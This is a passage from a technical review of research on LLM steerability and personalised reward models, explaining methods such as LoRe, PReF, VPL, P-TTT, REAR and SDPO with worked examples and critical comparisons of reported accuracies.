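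Two follow-up tests make the cause of the improvement less clear. Training on ordinary skills in the same format gave the same average loss on steering tasks with fixed answers as training on an equally small sample of Spectrum Suite. The Spectrum Suite data did help with variety and with matching distributions, but much of the benefit for steering may come from practice at predicting a series of outputs, whatever they are about.

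The researchers also applied the method to models that had already been instruction-tuned. These models' loss on those steering tasks fell from 2.62 to 1.08 times that of the standard Spectrum-Tuned models. Instruction tuning had apparently preserved the models' ability to be steered, or at least left it easy to restore.

### Isolating one-sided training

Spectrum Suite does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because the training that turns a pretrained model into an instruction-tuned one may include supervised examples, several kinds of preference training and verifiable rewards. Sorensen and colleagues left a comparison of these stages to future work and tested no models larger than 14 billion parameters.

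In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers that reflected opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model towards each end. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama-3.1. The test questions also covered work and family, two areas of life that they had left out of training.

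At regular points in training, the researchers asked the models the test questions both without guidance and with instructions to follow one side or the other. They counted a question as steerable only if the model followed the instruction in both directions. All three models were highly steerable at the start. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon gave the trained side's answer to nearly every unguided question. As training went on, they also became less able to give the other side's answer when told to. The same happened with RLHF and DPO, and for a given amount of training it was worse when the KL penalty was weaker.

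Preference training can therefore reduce steerability, as can supervised fine-tuning. The common factor in these experiments was a training signal that always favoured one side. RLHF can push a model strongly towards one side even when raters are divided, because optimisation amplifies the majority's preference.

Dierking and colleagues then tested whether steering failed because the models could not tell which answer matched the instruction, or because they could tell but did not give that answer. They showed a model both answers with a description of one side, and asked which answer expressed it. On most questions where steering had failed, the model also chose the wrong answer here. Further training on this recognition task alone restored much of the lost steerability, and the model mostly kept its default. A developer could therefore keep a strong default without giving up the ability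 to override it.

The recognition test may exaggerate how much the models had forgotten. It used the same two-answer format as the training, so a model that had learned to always pick the individualist answer would fail even if it still understood the difference between the two answers. Some versions that no longer picked the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words, although this ability also declined with more training.

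The researchers treat the default as a separate problem. In their proposed method, developers must decide how often each perspective should appear in answers to unguided questions, and training then maximises reward while keeping the model close to those proportions. In theory, this changes only the balance between perspectives, because responses within each perspective keep the same relative probabilities as under standard RLHF. In their experiments, the method raised the reward on one dimension while moving the model's answers on another closer to the chosen proportions.

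These experiments used much more one-sided training than a commercial assistant would normally receive. OpenAI had already post-trained GPT-4.1 mini when Dierking and colleagues started, and the model could still follow either side when told to, so ordinary post-training does not seem to have prevented it from acting on a clearly stated preference. The instruction-tuned models in Spectrum Suite had a harder task, because they usually had to infer a person's preferences from a few of that person's choices.

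## Learning a new user's preferences from a few comparisons

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models like InstructGPT's could predict the choices of people who had given no training data. They split their labellers into five groups and, for each group, trained reward models on the comparisons of the other four and tested them on that group. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by labellers they had not.

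The new labellers were very similar to the old ones, so the drop of less than three points may understate how much accuracy would fall for other people. Both groups had passed the same screening test, which partly measured how closely their rankings agreed with the researchers', and both followed the same instructions. An average can also hide poor accuracy for some people. A model that predicts 80% of choices for four-fifths of people and 30% for everyone else has an average accuracy of 70%.

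A personalised reward model, whose scores depend on who the user is, might do better for that remaining fifth. But it must first learn what they like, and most users will compare only a handful of responses. Fitting a model to a new user from so little data is called few-shot adaptation.

### What knowing the user is worth

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give the example of a subjective question with two answers, where 51% of people prefer one and 49% the other. If a system can't tell users apart, always giving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of them every time, while choosing each answer as often as users prefer it disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that knows each user's preference can avoid disappointing anyone.

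The benefit of knowing the user depends on how settled each person's taste is. Let z be the probability that a particular user prefers the first answer. Without knowing the user, a system's best possible success rate is the larger of two numbers, the average of z over all users and one minus that average. A system that knows the user can choose the likelier answer for each person, so its success rate is the larger of z and 1 − z, averaged over all users, which is never lower than the rate without knowing the user.

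If every user in the example has a fixed preference, knowing the user raises the success rate from 51% to 100%. If instead 51% of users choose the first answer 80% of the time and the rest choose the second answer 80% of the time, the success rate rises from 50.6% to 80%. But if every user has the same 51% chance of choosing the first answer, knowing the user does not raise the success rate.

### Shared features and personal weights

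Training a separate reward model for each user would take far more comparisons than most people would ever make. Barreto and colleagues therefore split the reward model into a part shared by all users and a small part for each user. Two other teams proposed essentially the same design at about the same time, in *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), where the method is called PReF.

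The shared part is a neural network that describes each response y with a short list of numbers, called features and written φ(y). The personal part is a list of weights, w_user, with one weight for each feature. A response's score for a particular user is

r_user(y) = w_user · φ(y),

which means multiplying each feature by the user's weight for it and adding up the results. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability that this user prefers y to y′ as sigmoid(w_user · (φ(y) − φ(y′))).

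Developers train the features and the raters' weights together, so the data must record which rater made each choice. An anonymous ID is enough. For a new user, developers freeze the features and fit only that person's weights. This is logistic regression, so training can't get stuck on a solution that only looks like the best one.

Recommender systems use the same idea. People's scores for responses can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each response. Almost all of the cells are empty, because each person has judged only a few responses. If everybody's taste is a different mixture of the same few themes, the full table is the product of two much smaller ones, one holding people's weights and the other holding responses' features. Mathematicians call such a table low-rank, which is where LoRe gets its name. A language model can write far too many responses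 for each to have its own column, so the neural network computes a response's features from its text.

Suppose responses have two features, brevity and warmth, which the average user weights at 0.2 and 0.8. A new user picks a briefer but less warm response, then a briefer one that is equally warm, then a less warm one of the same length. The feature differences, chosen minus rejected, are (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, −1). The average weights give score differences of −0.6, 0.2 and −0.8. The model ranks a pair correctly when the score difference is positive, so the average weights get two of the three wrong.

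One step of logistic regression adds each feature difference to the weights, multiplied by the probability that the model had given to the wrong choice. These probabilities are 0.65, 0.45 and 0.69. With a step size of 1, the new weights are

brevity: 0.2 + 0.65 + 0.45 = 1.30

warmth: 0.8 − 0.65 − 0.69 = −0.54.

The score differences are now 1.83, 1.30 and 0.54, so the model ranks all three pairs correctly.

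Three choices don't determine this user's weights. Any positive weight on brevity and negative weight on warmth would rank these pairs correctly. Larger weights with the same signs would always fit better, so the weights would keep growing for as long as training continued. PReF avoids this by penalising large weights. In LoRe, a user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so it could represent this user only if one of its features was higher for cooler answers.

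Learned features also have no names, and their number and meaning depend on the training. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that the features can be mixed together without changing any score, as long as each user's weights are adjusted to compensate. To interpret their own features, they had GPT-4 compare the responses that scored highest and lowest on each one. Its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", resembled the traits the researchers had given their simulated users.

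### Tastes that no feature records

Suppose another user wants a source for every factual claim, but no feature records whether an answer has sources. If two answers are equally brief and warm, the difference between their features is (0, 0). The model then gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, whatever the user's weights are, even if the user always picks the one with sources.

The model may also learn something false about this user. If the answers with sources happened to be longer in the few pairs the user compared, the model would learn a preference for long answers and favour them even when they had no sources. More comparisons could correct the weight on length, but they could not add the missing feature for sources while the features stay frozen. Those features come from the raters' choices, so they will not include a criterion that those choices never reflected.

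An ordinary reward model may not provide the right features either. When Barreto and colleagues took one trained on everyone's pooled comparisons and refitted only its last layer to each new user, its accuracy was about the same as with no adaptation. This makes sense, because if half the raters like a quality and half dislike it, that quality hardly helps to predict the pooled choices, so the model is unlikely to learn to represent it. Barreto and colleagues suggest that developers could add features by hand for qualities such as safety and factual accuracy, but this would help only with criteria that somebody had thought of in advance.

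### More raters or more comparisons from each

Barreto and colleagues also worked out how the number of raters affects how well a reward model's results carry over to new people. Suppose m raters make n comparisons each, and the loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a given model's average loss on these comparisons and its expected loss over the whole population is at most

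(1/(3m)) · [g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ).

V_within measures how much the loss varies, on average, between comparisons by the same person. V_between measures how much the average loss varies from person to person.

One person's comparisons are not independent of each other, so the proof treats each rater's average loss over n comparisons as a single observation. The variance of that observation is V_within/n + V_between, because averaging reduces the variation within a person but not the variation between people. The observations from the m raters are independent, so Bernstein's inequality limits how far their average is likely to be from its expected value.

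Increasing n therefore removes only part of the error. The table shows the bound for invented variances of 0.04 within people and 0.01 between people, with δ = 0.05.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Largest likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a different rater. Spreading 10,000 comparisons over 1,000 people cuts the bound by almost three-quarters, while asking the same 100 people for unlimited comparisons barely lowers it.

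Collecting only one comparison from each rater would not work for a model with personal weights, which needs several comparisons to learn a rater's taste. Barreto and colleagues apply the bound to the complete procedure by treating the comparisons used to fit a person's weights as part of the model's input. Each rater must then provide those comparisons and at least one more to measure the loss. The practical advice is to recruit many raters and ask each for only slightly more comparisons than it takes to fit their weights.

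The theory also implies that a personalised model may need more data than a shared one to do equally well if everyone has the same preferences. This is because the bound for a trained model grows with the range of models that training could have chosen, and allowing different scores for different people widens that range.

### Ways to find a new user's weights

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier method, variational preference learning (VPL). A neural network called an encoder converts a user's comparisons into a short code, which the reward model receives as an extra input. This is quick and requires no fitting of weights to new users, but it relies on the encoder to interpret the comparisons correctly. When Bose and colleagues gave VPL more comparisons from new users, the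 codes hardly changed and accuracy improved little.

LoRe and the model of Barreto and colleagues both fit the weights directly, as in the worked example. They differ mainly in their features. LoRe's features are weighted sums of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for each response, while Barreto and colleagues trained a complete 2-billion-parameter language model to produce theirs.

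PReF fits the weights in a similar way but also chooses which responses the user compares. It picks the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict from the user's earlier choices. The user in the worked example has shown a liking for brevity and a dislike of warmth, but has never chosen between a brief, warm answer and a long, cool one. With a small penalty on the weights, PReF's measure of uncertainty is about a third higher for that pair than for another choice between a brief, cool answer and a long, warm one. In a test by Shenfeld and colleagues, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 chosen at random.

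PReF's features are harder to train because they work best when several people judge the same pairs. PReF also multiplies the features by the raters' weights, so training both from random starting values can give very different results each time. To make training more stable, PReF first finds the few patterns that best reproduce the whole table of recorded choices, then starts training from those.

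Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, focus on the weights that a new user starts with. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, simulates adapting to a new user during training. It takes one step from the starting weights using a tenth of a rater's comparisons, then measures the loss on the rest. Training adjusts the features and the starting weights to reduce this loss, with more emphasis on raters whose loss stays high.

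The starting weights matter because a few small steps can't change them much. In the worked example, a single step from (0.2, 0.8) was enough. If the average weights had been (0.2, 3), the same step would have given about (1.59, 1.10), and the model would still predict that this user likes warmth.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines VPL's encoder with shared features. The encoder turns each comparison into an estimate of the user's position in a space of preferences, with a variance that measures the estimate's uncertainty. It then averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. For example, an estimate of 0 with variance 1 and an estimate of 1 with variance 0.25 combine to give 0.8 with variance 0.2. Each shared feature also has a position and a variance,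 and features closer to the user get more weight.

Variational reward factorisation also makes less confident predictions when the score difference between two responses varies across features. Suppose one response scores 2 points higher than the other on one feature and the same on a second, equally weighted feature. The average difference is 1 point, for which the ordinary formula predicts a 73% chance that the user picks the higher-scoring response, while the adjusted formula predicts 70%.

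Because the encoder needs no fitting, it computes a user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds once the language model has read the comparisons. Three methods that do fit the weights take 83 to 114 milliseconds. Lee and colleagues calculate that the encoder would save more than 30 hours for a million users. This saving is useful but not decisive, because a person spends far longer than a tenth of a second comparing responses.

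### Tests on simulated users

Simulated users let researchers control how much users disagree. Barreto and colleagues defined 13 properties of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs. Each simulated user liked or disliked each property, so 8,192 different users were possible. The researchers trained on about 61,000 pairs of responses and tested on 500 users whose choices were not in the training data.

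With ten comparisons from each new user, the model predicted about 70% of their other choices. Accuracy improved with the number of training raters, in line with the theory. When the model had at least 32 features, it did almost as well on users with very diverse tastes as on users with similar tastes, while the shared model got worse as diversity increased. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten examples in their prompts, did no better than chance.

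These users suit the method unusually well because their tastes really are weighted sums of a few features. The two chat models may also have failed because the tastes were so strange. It is hard to tell from ten choices that someone is choosing between answers by the number of adverbs they contain.

Barreto and colleagues therefore also used existing reward models in place of people. They had eight such models for one dataset and ten for another, and used each in turn as the new user while training on the rest. They kept only pairs on which at least three of the models disagreed with the majority. After 50 comparisons, the personalised model matched or significantly beat the shared one in most cases. Each reward model already reflects an average over many people, so the models are probably more alike than individuals are.

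VPL's original test was easier because, according to Barreto and colleagues, it used only new comparisons from users VPL had trained on. On a close copy of that test, Barreto and colleagues' model scored 61.6%, compared with the 61.5% reported for VPL.

Bose and colleagues simulated 1,000 unseen users with PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models score every response. Each user weighted the ten scores differently and provided nine comparisons. When most users closely followed one of the ten models, LoRe predicted 93.3% of their choices, compared with 86.4% for a shared reward model. When preferences were more uniform, LoRe predicted 96.1% and the shared model 93.1%.

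Lee and colleagues did not reproduce this result when they repeated the test with a different base model. For the most diverse users, their shared reward model scored 90.5%, compared with 88.6% for LoRe, 86.9% for VPL and 81.1% for PReF. Their own method scored 95.1%. PReF had predicted 94.4% of its training users' choices, so it had learned those users' preferences well but did not adapt to new users. The shared model may have been a stronger baseline here because Lee and colleagues retrained the whole language model, whereas Bose and colleagues had trained only one layer on top of a frozen model.

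### Tests on real people

Two datasets that record which person made each choice have become the usual tests: the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected, and PRISM. From the Reddit data, Bose and colleagues used the 40 annotators with at least 50 comparisons, trained on 20 and treated the other 20 as new users with 50 comparisons each. From PRISM, they kept people with at least six conversations and split them into 643 for training and 643 unseen users, who had about four comparisons each. Cai and colleagues followed nearly the same procedure, and Lee and colleagues used the same two datasets.

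The table shows accuracy in predicting the choices of people who were not in the training data. For the Reddit summaries, each training annotator provided 150 comparisons. Scores in different rows are comparable only if the same team produced them.

| Method | Team that ran the test | Reddit, shared model | Reddit, personalised | PRISM, shared model | PRISM, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
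| VPL | Bose and colleagues | 64.3% | 62.7% | 61.0% | 58.2% |
| VPL | Cai and colleagues | 68.2% | 67.9% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| VPL | Lee and colleagues | 60.4% | 56.7% | 60.2% | 58.8% |
| LoRe | Bose and colleagues | 64.3% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| LoRe | Cai and colleagues | 68.2% | 68.8% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| LoRe | Lee and colleagues | 60.4% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 59.7% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Cai and colleagues | 68.2% | 69.5% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
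| Variational reward factorisation | Lee and colleagues | 60.4% | 62.4% | 60.2% | 61.6% |

Bose and colleagues reported a ten-point gain for LoRe on PRISM, by far the largest, but when the other two teams tested LoRe, it scored slightly below the shared model. Both teams were promoting a rival method, so they may have put less effort into optimising LoRe. However, their own methods improved on the shared model by only 0.7 and 1.4 points on PRISM, which makes a gain of ten points hard to believe.

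Cai and colleagues also report higher scores for Meta Reward Modeling, 69.8% and 65.2%, using a newer reward model to represent the responses. The table gives the scores with the older reward model, which most of the competing methods also used, so that the difference reflects the method of adaptation. When the researchers removed the practice at adaptation, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, the same as LoRe's. Using more than two features made hardly any difference.

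Several things could explain why gains on real people are so small. Stiennon and colleagues had trained their 40 annotators to agree with the researchers about what makes a good summary, so the annotators probably differ less than ordinary readers do. The labeller test from 2022 has the same weakness. PRISM's participants are much more varied, but each made very few comparisons, and the responses they chose between often didn't differ in the values that divide the participants. Participants also chose their own topics, which makes it difficult to separate what a person likes from what they talked about.

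In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, every personalised method became more accurate as the number of comparisons from each new user rose, though LoRe needed more comparisons before it improved noticeably. Lee and colleagues found that their method's advantage on PRISM was largest with just one comparison from a user, when it beat the next-best method by 1.9 points.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a method works for people with unusual tastes, so Cai and colleagues also looked at the tenth of unseen PRISM users for whom their method did worst. It correctly predicted only 37.9% of these users' choices, below the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra attention to difficult raters in training, the figure was 37.2%. Some of these users may have scored low by chance. If every user had six test comparisons and the model had a 65% chance of predicting each one correctly,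 the worst tenth would have an average accuracy of about 29%.

Personalisation may improve a model's calibration more than its accuracy. On PRISM, Lee and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.084 for the shared model and 0.027 for theirs. On the Reddit summaries, the error fell from 0.135 to 0.076 with 100 comparisons from each training annotator, but rose slightly with 150.

### From better predictions to better answers

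A reward model that predicts choices more accurately is useful only if it leads to responses that people prefer. The main experiments with LoRe did not test whether it does, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that theirs did not either. Testing this is difficult partly because the people whose preferences were recorded in an existing dataset are no longer available to judge new responses. Bose and colleagues point out that researchers usually use a language model as the judge instead, and that such judges may undervalue minority tastes.

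Simulated users can judge as many responses as necessary. Barreto and colleagues generated 40 responses to each test prompt and used best-of-n sampling to pick one with the shared reward model and another with a personalised model fitted to 30 comparisons. The personalised choice scored higher on the simulated users' true scores more often than the shared one did, and its advantage grew with n. The responses came from language models that were not represented in the training data, so the learned features also worked on unfamiliar text.

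Lee and colleagues ran a similar test for unseen PRISM users, and their method improved the win rate more than the other methods did, even for users with only three to five comparisons. Better prediction therefore seems to lead to better choices of response, at least when the model only has to pick from existing candidates.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on PRISM, using a language model to play the participants. PReF's answers beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. Answers that followed the participants' own written instructions won 61.9% of the time. This comparison probably favours PReF, because PReF learned from simulated choices and simulated users also judged the answers, whereas the instructions described what the real participants wanted.

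The strongest evidence for PReF comes from 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned each volunteer's preferences from the first 15 choices, using features it had already developed from simulated users. In the other 15, the volunteers compared GPT-4o's ordinary answer with a version adapted to their preferences, without knowing that the purpose of the test had changed. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

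This shows that 15 comparisons can be enough to produce answers that real people prefer, even with features that no real person helped to train. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adapting to each person, because the adapted answers might have had some quality that nearly all the volunteers liked, such as being shorter. The study could have separated these explanations by also showing each volunteer answers adapted to another volunteer's tastes, or answers chosen by a shared reward model.

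Strong optimisation against a personal reward model also risks over-optimisation. Cai and colleagues warn that the risk may be greater than with a shared model, because each person's reward depends on so few choices. In the worked example, the user's weights are 1.30 for brevity and −0.54 for warmth, so every further cut in length or warmth raises the score. A policy trained hard on these weights could give curt, one-word replies, even though the user only chose the briefer of two ordinary answers and gave no lower limit on length.

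A different kind of reward, used in *PAL* (2025) by Chen, Chen and colleagues, could represent such a limit. It describes each user by an ideal point and scores responses higher the closer they are to that point, so an answer can be too short as well as too long. So far, this has not made PAL better at predicting real people's choices. On PRISM, it scored 2.8 points below the shared model in Cai and colleagues' test and 0.6 points above it in Lee and colleagues' test.

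## Adapting to a user while the model is in use

A user who wants shorter answers today can't wait for a developer to collect new comparisons and run RLHF again, so the system has to adapt during use. Researchers have tried putting examples of the user's choices in the prompt, temporarily changing a few of the model's weights, changing how the system chooses among candidate answers, and continuing to train the model on the user's conversations.

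| Method | What the user provides | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Earlier choices between responses | Only the model's input |
| Test-time training | Earlier choices between responses | A few weights, for that user only |
| REAR | A preference stated in words | Which candidate answer the user receives |
| Learning from follow-ups | Ordinary replies in a conversation | The model's weights, lastingly |

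### Examples in the prompt

The simplest method is to put a user's earlier comparisons in a reward model's prompt, with each response labelled as chosen or rejected, and have the model score a new response. The system can use each comparison as soon as the user makes it. Spectrum Suite tested language models in a similar way and found that instruction tuning often made them overconfident about a person's answers.

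In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models use the labels that show which response a user preferred. They trained models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters to score responses with four of a user's comparisons in the prompt. They then swapped the labels on some of those comparisons without changing the text. They counted only swaps that implied the user would now prefer the other response to the new prompt, and only predictions that had been correct before the swap. A model that used the labels properly would have changed its prediction every time, but on average the predictions changed in only 14.05% of cases.

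The models did make some use of the examples. One dataset had two types of simulated user, one preferring the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. On this dataset, the examples raised accuracy on the training data from about 49% to at least 97%, but accuracy on new prompts was only 53.3% for the smaller model and 51.9% for the larger. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognising which questions appeared in the user's history. Recognising a question may help a model recall an answer from training, but it doesn't help with a new prompt.

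Telling the smaller model to pay attention to the labels did not solve the problem. The share of predictions that changed rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on the same dataset, but fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on another dataset, which had four types of user.

The model predicts new choices barely better than chance, so it has hardly learned the users' preferences. That failure probably also explains why it is insensitive to the labels. Larger models may use the labels better, but the experiment shows that a reward model can train on thousands of labelled examples without learning what the labels mean.

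### How strongly a user prefers one answer

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that choices alone are not enough, even with unlimited examples. Their proof covers a very simple model with one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism language models use to combine information from different parts of a prompt.

Each example consists of a feature difference d between two responses and a choice z, which is 1 if the user chose the first response and −1 otherwise. The model averages z·d over the examples and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix that it learned in training. This gives its estimate of the user's weights. If the true weights are w and choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with κ = 1, then with enough examples the average approaches

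average of tanh(w·d/2)·d.

The function tanh levels off at 1, so the average understates strong preferences more than weak ones. A fixed matrix can't correct this for every user.

Suppose that each example pair differs by one point in either brevity or warmth, and that a user's weights are 4 for brevity and 1.5 for warmth. The averages are then proportional to tanh(2) = 0.96 and tanh(0.75) = 0.64, so brevity seems only 1.5 times as important as warmth, when it is 2.7 times as important. Suppose the user then compares two answers, and the first is one point briefer but two points less warm than the second. The first answer's true score is higher by 4 − 3 = 1, so the user picks it 73% of the time. If the matrix treats both features alike, the model predicts that the user will prefer the second answer, because 0.96 − 2 × 0.64 is negative. A different matrix could give the right prediction for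 this user, but no single matrix gives the right predictions for every user.

Sun and colleagues propose recording how long each choice takes. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person's leaning drifts towards the better option, with random wobbles, until it reaches a threshold. The drift is faster when the difference in value, δ, is larger. The average choice is then tanh(δ/2) and the average time is tanh(δ/2)/(2δ), so

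δ = average choice / (2 × average time).

With δ = 1, the average choice is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23. With δ = 4, they are 0.96 and 0.12. Dividing the average choice by twice the average time recovers δ in both cases, and a fixed matrix is then sufficient.

Response times also helped GPT-2, a small, early language model that the proof does not cover. They raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% on simulated preferences unlike those in training. In data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, accuracy for people left out of training rose from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 example choices, and from 58.1% to 60.5% with four.

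The paper's proof does not support its claim that adapting from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible" even for expressive models. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, their frequencies show how strong a preference is. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a user's weights, uses this information and finds the right weights given enough varied choices, so the simple model fails because of how it processes the examples.

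Response times could still be useful when examples are scarce, but they would be harder to interpret for chatbot answers than for food choices, because people take longer to read long answers, whatever they think of them. The theory also averages each comparison over many people with identical preferences, while a real user usually makes a comparison once. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reliable response times may be difficult to collect.

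### Temporary weights from a user's comparisons

Wang and colleagues tried to make the labels impossible to ignore. Their method, Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), stores a user's comparisons in the reward model's weights instead of its prompt. In some of the model's layers, one matrix, W, serves as a temporary memory. The model reads both responses in a comparison, and each one produces a list of numbers in that layer, k₊ for the chosen response and k₋ for the rejected one. The method then updates the matrix:

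W ← W + η · v · (k₊ − k₋)ᵀ,

where η is the step size and v is a direction derived from the weights that produce the final score.

Suppose only one layer has such a matrix and v points in the direction that raises the score. When the model reads a new response with numbers k, the stored comparisons change that response's score in proportion to the sum of (k₊ − k₋)·k. The score goes up if the response is more like the ones the user chose, and down if more like the ones they rejected. The model learns to produce numbers for which this works well during ordinary training beforehand.

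Swapping every label exactly reverses the change that the user's comparisons make to the score. The prediction may not flip, because the model's original score also counts. If response A leads by 1 point on the original score and the user's comparisons add 0.4, its lead is 1.4 points before the swap and 0.6 after. When Wang and colleagues repeated their label-swapping test with P-TTT, the predictions changed in 77.81% of cases.

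The update resembles one step of fitting a user's weights, except that every comparison counts equally, even those the model already predicts well. It takes one pass through the comparisons and starts from the same original weights for each user. Scoring was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as with examples in the prompt, and at least six times as fast as retraining the model for each user.

The table shows how often the 0.5-billion-parameter model correctly predicted the user's choice, with four comparisons from each user. It includes Meta Reward Modeling, the method that trains a model to adapt to new users.

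| Dataset | Shared model | Examples in prompt | Meta Reward Modeling | P-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two user types | 49.88% | 53.33% | 69.55% | 75.40% |
| Four user types | 58.35% | 60.46% | 59.40% | 64.00% |
| PersonalLLM | 48.83% | 51.05% | 58.23% | 61.27% |

P-TTT came first on every dataset, but this is weak evidence of how well it would work for new people. All the users were simulated. In the first two datasets, training and testing used the same types of user and differed only in the prompts. In PersonalLLM, half of the test comparisons came from 20 unseen users, but the paper reports one accuracy for seen and unseen users together. The shared model also did no better than chance on PersonalLLM, whereas Bose and colleagues' shared model predicted at least 86% of choices in their version of the dataset, so the results of the two tests are not comparable.

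### Ranking answers by a stated preference

Users can often simply say what they want. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, use a stated preference to rank candidate answers, without a separate reward model. The language model writes several answers, and the system calculates how probable each one is with and without the preference in the prompt. Apart from an optional discount for later tokens, the score of answer y is

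log π(y | question) + λ · [log π(y | question, preference) − log π(y | question)].

The part in brackets measures how much more likely the answer becomes when the model is given the preference. With λ = 1, the score is the answer's ordinary log-probability given the question and the preference. Zhang and colleagues usually set λ to 20, which gives the preference far more influence.

In their example, a student who dislikes games asks for enjoyable ways to study mathematics. Suppose an answer that recommends a maths game has a log-probability of −40 without the preference and −44 with it, while an answer that recommends a study group has −46 without it and −45 with it. At λ = 1, the game scores higher (−44 against −45) because it was much more likely without the preference. At λ = 20, the study group scores higher (−26 against −120).

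The formula comes from the same result as DPO, which lets developers treat a model's probabilities as if they came from a reward. REAR splits that reward into one part for the question and another for the preference. But any two sets of probabilities can be split this way, so the derivation doesn't show that the preference part measures what the user would like. Whether it does depends on how well the model understands the stated preference.

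Zhang and colleagues tested REAR with a 7-billion-parameter model on PrefEval, a benchmark of conversations in which a user reveals a preference and later asks a related question. When the user had stated the preference explicitly, the model's usual answers scored 67.0. Using REAR to choose the best of 16 answers raised the score to 74.1, and using it to guide a search through partly written answers raised it to 77.7. When the conversation only implied the preference, the three scores were much lower, at 12.0, 16.2 and 19.1.

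Scores fell steeply in longer conversations. With five extra turns between the explicit preference and the question, the usual answers scored 13.3 and the guided search 33.4. With 100 extra turns, the scores were 4.0 and 7.2. REAR can't help much if the preference has almost stopped affecting the model's answers, because the part in brackets is then close to zero for every answer. It also needs at least one suitable candidate, which a model may not produce if its answers are very uniform.

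### Learning from what users write next

Users also reveal their preferences when they reply to a model's answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model answers, "YES, water is wet," and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only."

Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), turns this reply into a training signal. It shows the model the original prompt again, this time with the reply as a hint, and calculates how likely the model would have been to write each token of its original answer. The signal for each token is

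log P(token | prompt, reply) − log P(token | prompt).

Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. Suppose the model had a 50% chance of continuing after "YES", and the hint lowers this to 5%. The signal for continuing is log(0.05/0.5), or −2.3, so after training the model is more likely to stop after one word. REAR's bracket compares whole answers in a similar way, but REAR uses the comparison to choose an answer and leaves the model unchanged.

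The method needs no ratings or reward model, so it can learn from ordinary conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 real conversations between users and older OpenAI models, selected because they contained feedback. The trained model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and it also improved slightly on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, and mathematics and coding. When the model was trained on a random sample of conversations instead, its AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7, and its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

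To test adaptation to one person, the researchers simulated a user who wanted concise, casual summaries suitable for beginners. After 50 replies, the adapted model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 replies more than 95% of the time. The adapted model did as well as or better than a model that had the user's full profile in its prompt. When the researchers reversed the preference after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its behaviour. In another test, it learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

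These win rates may be too high because the same language model both simulated the user and judged the summaries. A commercial service would also need to keep each user's changes separate, so that one person's wish for casual language doesn't affect everyone's answers.

### What Personalized RewardBench measures

Each of these papers tested its own method, whereas *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test for reward models. The test contains 2,830 questions from different users about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. Each question comes with a profile of the user's earlier posts and a rubric of what the user wants the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response meant to satisfy the rubric and another meant not to, and the reward model has to score the first higher.

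Gemini 3 Flash also did best as a judge, with 72.4%, 75.9% and 75.5% in the three areas, and no other model scored higher in any of them. The models never saw the user's profile in this test, so they could not adapt to that user. Their scores show how often a general idea of a good answer happens to match what a particular user wants.

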